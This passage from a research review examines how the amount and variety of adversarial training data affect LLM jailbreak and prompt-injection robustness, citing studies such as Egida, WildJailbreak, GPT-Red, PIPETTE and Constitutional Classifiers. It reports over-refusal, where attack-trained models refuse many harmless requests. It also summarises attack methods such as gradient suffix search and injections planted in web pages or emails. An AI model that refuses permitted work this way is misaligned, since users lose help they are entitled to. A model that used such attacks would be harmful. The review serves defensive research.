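|---|---|---|---|
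| Llama 8B | 34.7% → 3.8% | 3.5% → 3.7% | 32.4% → 31.9% |
| Llama 70B | 27.4% → 0.9% | 0.8% → 34.7% | 2.2% → 35.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 47.1% → 32.2% | 2.1% → 2.9% | 17.5% → 24.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 23.5% → 12.5% | 1.5% → 1.6% | 10.2% → 17.0% |

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained each model on smaller amounts of data. More examples generally meant fewer failures, but three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000. Llama 8B needed only 1,000 to become safer than Qwen 72B, which had been the safer model at the start. Qwen 7B's failure rate instead fell roughly in a straight line as the training set grew, with no sign of levelling off at the largest size. The longest training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at cloud prices.

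Llama-Guard-3-8B classified which answers counted as failures. It agreed with human labellers on 78% of a sample of 1,000 answers, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. The same classifier had helped to select the safe answers for training, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that it classifies as safe.

### Number, topics and attack styles

The researchers trained models on examples from one, two, four or six topics, and on one to twelve attack styles, to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. More variety reduced the failure rate in some cases, but not significantly. The number of examples had a stronger effect.

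This seems to contradict the idea that missing kinds of attack cause plateaus. Training on Egida cut Llama 8B's failure rate by almost 90%, even though every style in the test set was missing from the training set. Under Novikov's model, in which learning one kind of attack never helps with another, the failure rate would not have changed. The twenty styles evidently have enough in common that training on some protects against others.

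The training and test attacks may have been too similar to make a demanding test. Many of them insert a request into a reusable template, and variants of one published attack family appeared in both the training and test sets. Nobody adapted an attack to the trained models either. The result shows that variety among these styles mattered little, but not how well the training would work against a kind of attack that shares nothing with them.

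Attack success also varied much more by style than by topic, and the most successful style differed from model to model. A developer who can't collect examples of every attack should therefore probably test many styles on the model before deciding which examples to add.

Even a large collection may contain few useful examples for a particular model. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran 5,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama-3-8B, 64 times each. More than half (2,607) never produced a harmful answer. Another 2,388 succeeded at least once but not every time, and within the half of those that the model resisted more easily, 76% succeeded in at most three of the 64 attempts. Doubling such a collection mostly adds prompts that the model already handles well, which is one reason returns diminish.

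### The cost in refused harmless requests

The formula for preference training contains no term for harmless requests, so a model can satisfy it either by learning to recognise harmful requests or by refusing more often in general.

Llama 70B's refusals of harmless requests rose sharply after about 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000. Its average on a group of standard tests hardly changed (57.5% before and 57.7% after), but on open-ended questions its score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.726 to 0.038. A developer who looked only at the failure rate and the standard tests would have thought it was the best of the four models.

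Qwen 72B was trained with nearly the same settings, and its refusal rate stayed stable on the main harmless set but rose on the harder one. The settings alone therefore don't explain what happened to Llama 70B. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the makers' technical reports that explains the difference between the two model families.

According to HPAI-BSC, the smaller Llama model's refusals of harmless requests barely changed over the whole Egida training set. But when the researchers added data from other sources, refusals rose to about 35% on the main harmless set and 70% on the harder one at 50,000 examples. Qwen 72B's refusals stayed stable even at 100,000 examples. The extra data also changed the mix of requests, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the increase.

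Gupta and colleagues found a large drawback with far fewer examples. They took the 2,388 attacks that sometimes succeeded, paired each with one of the model's own safe answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the hardest half or a random half. In some versions, they alternated the attacks with an equal number of look-alikes, which have the role play and elaborate framing of a jailbreak but contain a harmless request. The table shows failures and look-alike refusals on test prompts from the WildJailbreak data set.

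| Training examples | Failures on attacks | Refusals of harmless look-alikes | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

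Training on attacks alone cut failures from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. It also raised refusals from 20–22% to 74–84% on two sets of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Training on ordinary harmless prompts raised these refusals much less, so the attacks caused most of the increase. Adding look-alikes to the training data lowered refusals to 30–51%, but failures rose by three to five percentage points. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern more strongly. Training on attacks alone cut its failures from 20.1% to about 1% and raised its look-alike refusals to 90–94%. With look-alikes added, its failures rose to 3.4–6.8% and its refusals fell to 52–72%.

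### Why refusals spread

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that refusals spread to harmless prompts because harmful training prompts also contain harmless parts. For example, a harmful prompt might ask for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusing with harmless parts such as "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video.

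To test this, the researchers had another model remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. Afterwards it refused 71%, even though the training had included harmless prompts with normal answers. The rate fell to 45% when they reworded the requests to be less like the originals.

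The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. The uncensored Llama refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the training mix included about 22,000 general instructions, but 1% when 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful ones replaced them. On one set of harmful requests, the failure rate was 8.0% with the smaller mix and 1.4% with the larger one, both far below the 85.7% before training. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, which can overcount or undercount them.

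The wording of the safe answers has an effect too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and between 256 and 2,048 plainly harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests were a stock refusal, an explanation of the danger with no stock refusal, or both. The table shows how often the Llama model failed to answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous:

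| Harmful requests in training | Stock refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| 512 | 68% | 25% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 29% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 30% | 65% |

Training on explanations alone gave the fewest false refusals at every training-set size, on all four models. Training on stock refusals alone gave more false refusals with 2,048 examples than with 256 on every model, and the extra examples improved safety only slightly. The Llama model trained on stock refusals complied with 3% of one set of harmful requests after 256 examples and 1% after 2,048. Almost all the safety gain on these plain requests came from the first 256 examples or fewer.

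Kim and Kim traced part of the false-refusal problem to repetition. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation raised the Llama model's false refusals from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. A fixed opening seems easy for the model to associate with alarming words. With 256 examples, models trained on explanations resisted jailbreaks about as well as those trained on both parts. They did not repeat that comparison at the larger sizes.

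### Harmless look-alikes and the WildJailbreak data

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) strongly influenced the practice of training on attacks and look-alikes together. It collected tricks that users had tried from logs of real chatbot conversations, grouped them into about 5,700 clusters, and used language models to combine them into new attacks. The resulting data set, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. The prompts are of four types: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that sound harmful, jailbreaks, and harmless look-alikes of jailbreaks.

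The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and different selections of these types:

| Safety examples | Failures on WildJailbreak attacks | Failures on attacks from another source | Failures on plain harmful requests | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes only | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
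| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests did little to protect against jailbreaks, and training on jailbreaks only partly protected against plain requests. More examples of one type would probably not have made up for the absence of the other, so the type of example mattered here in a way that the variety of Egida's templates did not.

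The model trained only on harmful prompts had the lowest failure rate on WildJailbreak's own attacks, but it refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes and failed on 36.7% of attacks from another source. A model trained on harmless prompts as well failed on 14.0% of those attacks, perhaps because it couldn't rely on superficial signs of WildJailbreak's style. Leaving out the harmless prompts presumably also made the training set smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including them.

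In a separate test of dataset size, the researchers combined 150,000 general examples with up to 60,000 safety examples. The first 2,000 safety examples brought a large improvement, but it took tens of thousands more to raise the average of two rates, attacks resisted and harmless prompts answered, above 95%. The first 2,000 examples also brought most of the gains in Egida, but those models had already had safety training, and the main measure did not include harmless prompts.

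WildJailbreak has since become a common source of training and test prompts. Gupta and colleagues took their attacks and look-alikes from it, and Kim and Kim used it as one of their jailbreak tests. A model trained on WildJailbreak will tend to do better on its test prompts than on unfamiliar attacks, as the gap between 1.7% and 14.0% in the last row suggests.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless data into safety training. They found that training on attacks mixed with general preference data always gave a higher failure rate than training on attacks alone. But they measured only failures in those comparisons, and the harmless data did not resemble attacks. Gupta and colleagues also saw failures rise when they added harmless prompts, but accepted the increase because needless refusals fell so much.

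It isn't clear why look-alikes almost eliminated the problem in 2024 but only reduced it in 2026. The WildJailbreak models were trained on about 50,000 of them, while Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 1,200 and had started out refusing a fifth of such prompts. An experiment that kept the attacks fixed and varied only the number of look-alikes would show whether adding more reduces the problem further.

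### Plotting both rates

A single graph should show the rate of refusing harmless prompts on the horizontal axis and the failure rate under adversarial prompts on the vertical axis, with one point for each training set size. If the points move straight down as data are added, the model is getting better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. If they move down and to the right, at least part of the improvement may come from general caution.

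A simple baseline helps to tell how much. Suppose a model fails on a share A of attacks and refuses a share B of harmless prompts, and somebody makes it refuse additional prompts at random. When its refusal rate on harmless prompts reaches R, its failure rate will be

A · (1 − R)/(1 − B)

On the graph, this is a straight line from the original model to the corner where the model refuses everything and never fails. A model on this line has no better judgement than the original.

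For Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, A is 11.5% and B is 22.4%. Training on the hardest attacks raised R to 83.8%. Random refusals at that rate would give a failure rate of 2.4%, and the measured rate was 2.1%. Training on a random half of the attacks gave a measured rate of 3.1%, compared with 3.2% for random refusals. On this test, attack-only training did hardly better than refusing about three quarters or more of all jailbreak-like prompts at random. It did better on the 3-billion-parameter model, where the failure rate was about half of what random refusals would give.

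The versions with look-alikes are clearly below the line for random refusals, with measured rates of 5.1% for the hardest attacks and 7.9% for the random ones, compared with 7.6% and 10.4%. Doing better than random refusals is a low standard, however, because the original model could also be made to refuse more prompts, starting with those it rates most suspicious.

A rough estimate of that stricter standard assumes that the original model in effect scores each prompt on how much it resembles an attack and refuses any prompt above some threshold. It also assumes that the scores for attacks and look-alikes follow two bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold until the model refuses 30% of the look-alikes would then cut its failure rate to about 7.6%, almost exactly what training on random attacks and look-alikes achieved. Lowering it until the model refuses 49% of them would cut the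 failure rate to 2.7%, better than the 5.1% from training on the hardest attacks and look-alikes. If the assumptions are roughly right, none of the four attack-trained versions was better than the original model at telling attacks from look-alikes.

On the same kind of graph, Egida's Llama 8B moves almost straight down, with its failure rate falling from 34.7% to 3.8% and no increase in refusals. Even Llama 70B ends far below the 18% failure rate that random refusals would have produced. But the harmless prompts in those tests only sounded dangerous and did not imitate jailbreaks, so a model that refuses anything in an attack template could still look good on the graph. The WildJailbreak model trained only on harmful prompts had this problem. It refused 10.0% of plain harmless questions, close to the 8.8% refused by the model trained on all four types, but it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts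 that imitated jailbreaks.

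## Training on new attacks made against the current model

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a model trains on it, because the model learns to resist more of the prompts. Developers can instead make new attacks against the current model, train it on the ones that succeed, and then repeat the process with the retrained model.

Novikov's model illustrates how much this could reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of attack, and a language model can learn each kind from one example. A developer who collects attacks at random needs about 519 examples on average to cover all 100 kinds, because most of the later examples repeat a kind the language model has already learned. A developer who keeps only the attacks that still succeed needs exactly 100.

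In the same example, if the attacker can produce only 80 of the 100 kinds, its success rate falls to zero after 80 examples, yet the model still fails on 20% of all attacks. A falling success rate inside the loop may therefore mean that the model has become robust, or only that this attacker has run out of new attacks. Testers need attacks from another source to find out which.

### Twenty rounds with human attackers

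In early versions of the loop, people wrote the attacks, and most projects stopped after one to three rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds. The task was to decide whether a sentence definitely follows from a paragraph. For example, after a paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday's family, one worker correctly wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, but the model misjudged the sentence.

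Paid workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs using one of three methods:

- In the ordinary method, they wrote without seeing any model's answers.
- In the static method, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the dynamic method, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far.

Workers who fooled a model earned a bonus if other workers agreed on the correct answer. Each method produced 11,000 sentences, and about 7,000 to 7,700 of them passed this check. The retrained model became harder to fool over the rounds, while workers' success rate against the static model stayed roughly constant.

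The researchers trained the same starting model on the first round of each data set, then on the first two rounds, and so on. They tested each resulting model on about 980 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds but levelled off soon after. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data had an error rate of 15.6%, compared with about 21% for the one trained on ordinary data, a 26% reduction. Static data came in between.

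Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, but a large one covers more of the task. In samples of equal size, the dynamic data contained about 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary data and had longer sentences. It also offered fewer shortcuts, since a model given only the sentences, without the paragraphs, could guess 70% of its answers, compared with 75% for the ordinary data.

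A dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. A developer could have collected twice as many ordinary examples for the same money, but the plateau suggests the extra ones would have added little.

The improvement was limited to the ten paragraphs. On two tests that used other texts, none of the three methods did noticeably better than the starting model. Part of the benefit was also specific to the model the workers had tried to fool. When the researchers trained a different model on the same data, the dynamic set gave 16% fewer errors than the ordinary set, compared with 26% for the original model. The experts' test sentences were difficult but not adversarial, so the experiment shows fewer errors in general and did not test whether the model could resist a determined attacker.

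### Automated attacks on classifiers

Howe and colleagues replaced the human attackers with search programs, which let them run the training loop on models of many sizes. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They ran the loop on all the Pythia models, but only on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters.

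Most of the work was on six tasks with two possible answers each, so nobody needed a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The models had to decide

- whether an email was spam
- whether a film review was positive
- which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless
- whether two passwords matched
- which of two words was longer.

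The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary examples of a task. The main attack then added ten tokens to the end of a prompt and used the model's internal calculations to search for tokens that would change the answer. The attack is strong because it runs this search separately for every prompt, but it requires full access to the model.

In each training round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the failure rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, by which point the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. Further rounds brought the failure rate below 5% for models of all sizes.

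Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so the models did not become robust by getting worse at the task. By contrast, training only on attacks made some chatbots refuse harmless requests. One likely reason for the difference is that these models also trained on ordinary examples in every round. Another is that a spam filter cannot learn to refuse, which is a safe response to any attack on a chatbot.

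The low failure rates apply to a particular attack budget, because attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more compute, both before and after adversarial training. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. It succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute. The trained models also resisted a stronger version of the attack used in training.

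### Larger models need fewer examples but more computing

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters failed more often than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Size helped most clearly in a seventh test, which measured whether Qwen chat models complied with harmful requests under attack. Those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

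This explanation fits what happened in the loop. Larger models reached a given failure rate in fewer rounds, and therefore with fewer attacked examples. They still used more computing in total, because the computing needed to process one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a model ten times as large needed half as many rounds, for instance, it would use about five times as much computing. Making the attacks also takes more computing for larger models, since the search has to run the model many times.

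A model that learns from fewer examples saves money if people write the attacks at several dollars each. If a program generates them, the main cost is computing, and a smaller model reaches the same failure rate with less computing.

Each round of training reduced failures by a similar proportion in large and small models. Larger models that started with a lower failure rate kept that advantage, but it did not grow.

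### Attacks that differ from those in training

Training against the main attack also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text differently. The failure rate under BEAST was still falling at the end of the experiment.

Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. After training on randomly chosen tokens, the small models' failure rate under the main attack fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple methods can lower a failure rate from nearly 100%, but that a model that already fails less often needs more sophisticated methods, which it doesn't learn from random tokens.

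The position of the added text also mattered. In training, it was always at the end of the prompt. When the attacker put it 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or reached a plateau. When the attacker put it at the beginning, the training did not reliably help models of any size. The researchers tested this last case with only one training run per model, because moving the text to the beginning makes the attack require much more computation.

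They interpret the results to mean that large models can generalise to a position close to the one used in training, but that the beginning of the prompt is too far away. Processing order may also contribute. These models process text from left to right, so tokens at the beginning can affect how a model processes everything that follows, while tokens at the end can't change how it has already processed the text before them. A model that has learned to disregard strange text at the end may therefore not have learned to cope with it at the beginning.

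The training data contained no attacks at the beginning, so the plateau seems to come from missing coverage and does not show that these attacks exploit a structural flaw. Adding some of them to the training pool would test this explanation.

### What the attack–defence slopes mean

Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' spending. For Pythia models on the spam task, they estimated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted both amounts on logarithmic scales, where the relation is roughly a straight line. If D is the defender's computing, the attacker needs

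C · D^s

Here C is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute the attacker needs to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker's compute could grow more slowly than the defender's. For example, if s is 0.5 and the defender uses four times as much compute, the attacker needs only twice as much. If both use four times as much, the attacker's success rate rises.

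We can't tell from the slope which side spends more overall. The defender trains the model once, whereas this attack needs a new search for every prompt. A company with a few large models can afford a lot of training, and an attacker who wants to get thousands of different emails past a filter has to run thousands of searches. An attacker who needs only one success is in a much better position.

The lines also moved in the defender's favour as models grew, because larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. If this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. But this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

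### Training the attacker as well

The search program in these experiments adjusts its attacks to each new version of the model, but it doesn't get better at searching. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system in which the attacker learns too. OpenAI trained a language model to write attacks, mainly prompt injections, while training other models to resist them.

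In a typical training episode, a defender works on a task for a user, such as searching the web or writing code. The attacker, GPT-Red, gets a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and may change one thing the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts on the defender and use the results to revise them before submitting a final attack.

Reinforcement learning trains both the attacker and the defender. The attacker gets a reward if its final attack is valid and succeeds. The defender gets one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task, so it gets no reward for stopping work. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards, and the attacker has to find new ones.

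A smaller experiment tested whether training the attacker helps. The researchers trained a separate defender against each of three attackers: a language model with fixed weights that wrote attacks from instructions, the same kind of model that could also test and revise its drafts, and an attacker trained together with the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

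During joint training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist one type of attack and recovered when the attacker found another. A flat success rate would be hard to interpret because both sides might be improving at the same speed. To check for progress, the researchers ran later versions of the attacker against earlier versions of the defender. Later attackers nearly always did better.

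The attacks also had to stay varied. Against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to probe each defender. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of successful attacks by how often each worked over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one data set from each area of use, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs by itself.

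After training, GPT-5.6 failed against 11% to just under 50% of the attacks across these held-out attacks, data sets and areas. This is good evidence that training on easier attacks can help against harder ones and in unfamiliar settings, but many strong attacks still worked. Some of the remaining failures may not be real, because the researchers say that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes made a perfect score impossible.

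The lowest failure rate came from a separate test based on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models and could test and revise its attacks, as it had in training. GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each generation of models and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. The test included none of the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, so real attackers might succeed less often.

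They might also do better. The 4% is an average over attempts, and an attacker who can retry may succeed more often. GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the exercise measures resistance to a familiar attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, but those were a fixed set that people had written before the model existed.

These results don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the number of attacks, their variety, their difficulty and the computing spent on training all increased together. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI had also used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and successive models differed in many other ways. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a group of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6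 resisted 95.9%. Training on such attacks is a likely cause of such a large change, but the comparison can't show whether a tenth as many attacks would have been enough.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

Two studies from the University of Waterloo and Zhejiang University come closer to separating the effect of the number of attacks from the effect of their coverage. Both concern prompt injections against agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email.

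The first, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The highest failure rate of each defence averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. For Meta-SecAlign, the only defence that retrains the agent's own model, the rate rose from 4.5% to 25%.

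The comparison overstates the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The undefended model's highest failure rate rose from 46.2% to 57.5%, even though it had no defence for an attacker to get around.

The researchers then added automatically generated attacks to the training data. These came from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to produce successful attacks. The resulting model failed less often on the kinds of attack in its training data, but its failure rate on one unseen family of attacks was 30.7%, compared with 25.7% before any of this training.

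RL-Hammer's attacks were concentrated in two styles, a pattern researchers call mode collapse. An attacker rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for variety, so once it finds an attack that works, it produces many versions of it.

The five-point rise is weak evidence that the training did harm. With 420 cases, it is about 1.6 standard errors if the two measurements are treated as independent. Across five families of test attacks, the average failure rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of those families were the styles that RL-Hammer had concentrated on, so the average probably understates how often the model failed against unfamiliar attacks.

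The task-alignment study also tested a reward for variety. A language model described the strategy behind each successful attack, and the researchers used these descriptions to build a list of basic strategies. The attacker then received a higher reward for attacks that the list did not explain well. After each of five phases, the researchers trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on an unseen family. Without the variety reward, the defender's failure rate rose from 20% after the first phase to 25% after the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the final rates differ by only five points, and the run with the reward started with a much higher failure rate.

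### When a larger set of attacks did no better

The follow-up, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), compared three automated attackers on the same 560 tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith came from earlier research, while the third, PIPETTE-Red, was rewarded for new strategies. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each attacker's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates recorded examples of the right behaviour.

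They then tested each model on 40 cases from a different benchmark, using one fixed and two adaptive attacks that had not appeared in training. The table gives each model's highest failure rate across the three attacks.

| Attacker | Attacks collected, Qwen | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Attacks collected, Llama | Llama, RL | Llama, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
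| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith successfully attacked Qwen on about twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer did (69% compared with 33%) and collected two thirds more attacks, but training on its larger sets gave worse results in three of the four comparisons. With 40 test cases, three of the four differences between the two attackers are only one or two cases (2.5 percentage points each). The fourth, for Qwen trained with reinforcement learning, is eight cases, or about 1.9 standard errors. The additional attacks therefore brought no clear benefit, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that they did harm.

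He et al. blame a lack of coverage. They measured how well the strategies each method had found so far explained attacks from an unseen family, on a scale from 0 to 1. For attacks on Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE-Red eventually reached about 0.6, and models trained on its attacks had the lowest failure rate in all four comparisons.

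PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, and its sampling differed, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either. The number of attacks alone doesn't explain the table well, because going from RL-Hammer to PISmith added thousands of attacks on Qwen without a clear gain. A direct test would train on the same number of attacks from each collection and repeat the comparison with larger samples.

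In the Egida experiments, by contrast, the number of examples mattered more than the variety of attack styles. The two results are compatible because Egida's test attacks were fixed and resembled its training attacks, while the Waterloo tests included adaptive attackers, which could search for attacks the training had not covered.

### Learning more from the same attacks

The table also shows that the training method can matter as much as the choice of attacks. Supervised fine-tuning gave lower failure rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it often made the agents less useful. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and only 15% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. The fine-tuned model may resist attacks partly because it is less capable in general.

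Both studies therefore changed what the model had to learn from each attack. Before every action, it had to check whether anything it had just read was meant to redirect it, and whether the planned action served the user's original request. An attacker can reword an injection but can't change that request, so the second check doesn't depend on recognising a particular wording.

The task-alignment study tested Qwen3-4B in 40 cases under the study's strongest adaptive attack. The defender failed in 50% of cases when trained only on fixed attacks and in 17.5% when trained on generated attacks. Adding the reasoning check and separate rewards for security and for completing the user's task reduced failures to 7.5%. This last improvement was four cases, but it came from changing the training method, without additional attacks.

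He and colleagues extended the method by giving the model feedback on individual tokens as well as on whole tasks. Llama then completed 41% of ordinary tasks, about as many as before training. They also trained two larger models this way and tested them with an adaptive attack that could make up to 248 attempts per case. The failure rate fell from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attack prompts, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often with the same number of attempts.

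## Training data for classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train a guard classifier to screen its prompts and answers. The classifier has a simpler task than the main model because it only decides what to block.

### One threshold, two errors

A guard classifier is usually a language model fine-tuned on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each prompt or answer a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, where an attack gets through, but causes more false alarms.

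Suppose a classifier misses 20% of attacks at a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless prompts. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until the classifier blocks 5% of harmless prompts cuts the misses to about 6%, without any new data. A fall in misses as the training set grows is therefore weak evidence that the added data helped, unless the developer resets the threshold after each training run so that the classifier always blocks the same share of harmless prompts.

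### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes training data generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, restrict advice on purifying controlled chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then added variants of these examples, using methods such as translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques.

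One classifier reads prompts and another reads answers. The answer classifier predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an early version, and none reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But this version also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for deployment.

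The researchers trained an improved version on more data, with many more kinds of harmless example. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of a set of test jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. The test included techniques absent from the training data. However, the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on their jailbreak data, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new attacks.

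The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts the classifiers are tested on. The improved classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in the MMLU knowledge test but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Three scaling experiments

Sharma and colleagues then varied three things separately and measured the share of attacks that the classifiers caught at fixed false-alarm limits.

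- Classifier size. They trained models of five sizes on the same amount of data. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks, and for prompt classifiers the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also narrowed.
- Amount of data. They trained one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on subsets of the training data. Larger subsets gave substantially better results.
- Number of transformations. Classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data included more ways of rewriting the examples.

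The transformation experiment used about a quarter of the training text. If that amount stayed constant as the researchers added transformations, the improvement came from more varied text rather than more text.

The answer classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that only the prompts were unfamiliar, while the answers could be much like those in training. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to make the main model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. This part of the test therefore provides little evidence of how well an answer classifier handles unfamiliar answers.

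More examples did not always help. Automatically generated attacks helped the early version, but the researchers left them out of the improved one because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the restricted categories. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model, since training on poor attacks may make a classifier worse.

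### Why harmless examples help to catch attacks

In another experiment, the researchers removed the harmless examples generated from the constitution but kept a general pool of harmless text. Including the generated examples improved the attack detection rate by more than 40%.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to let them through, which also lets more attacks through. Training on harmless examples lowers the scores of ordinary questions, so the developer can use a lower threshold.

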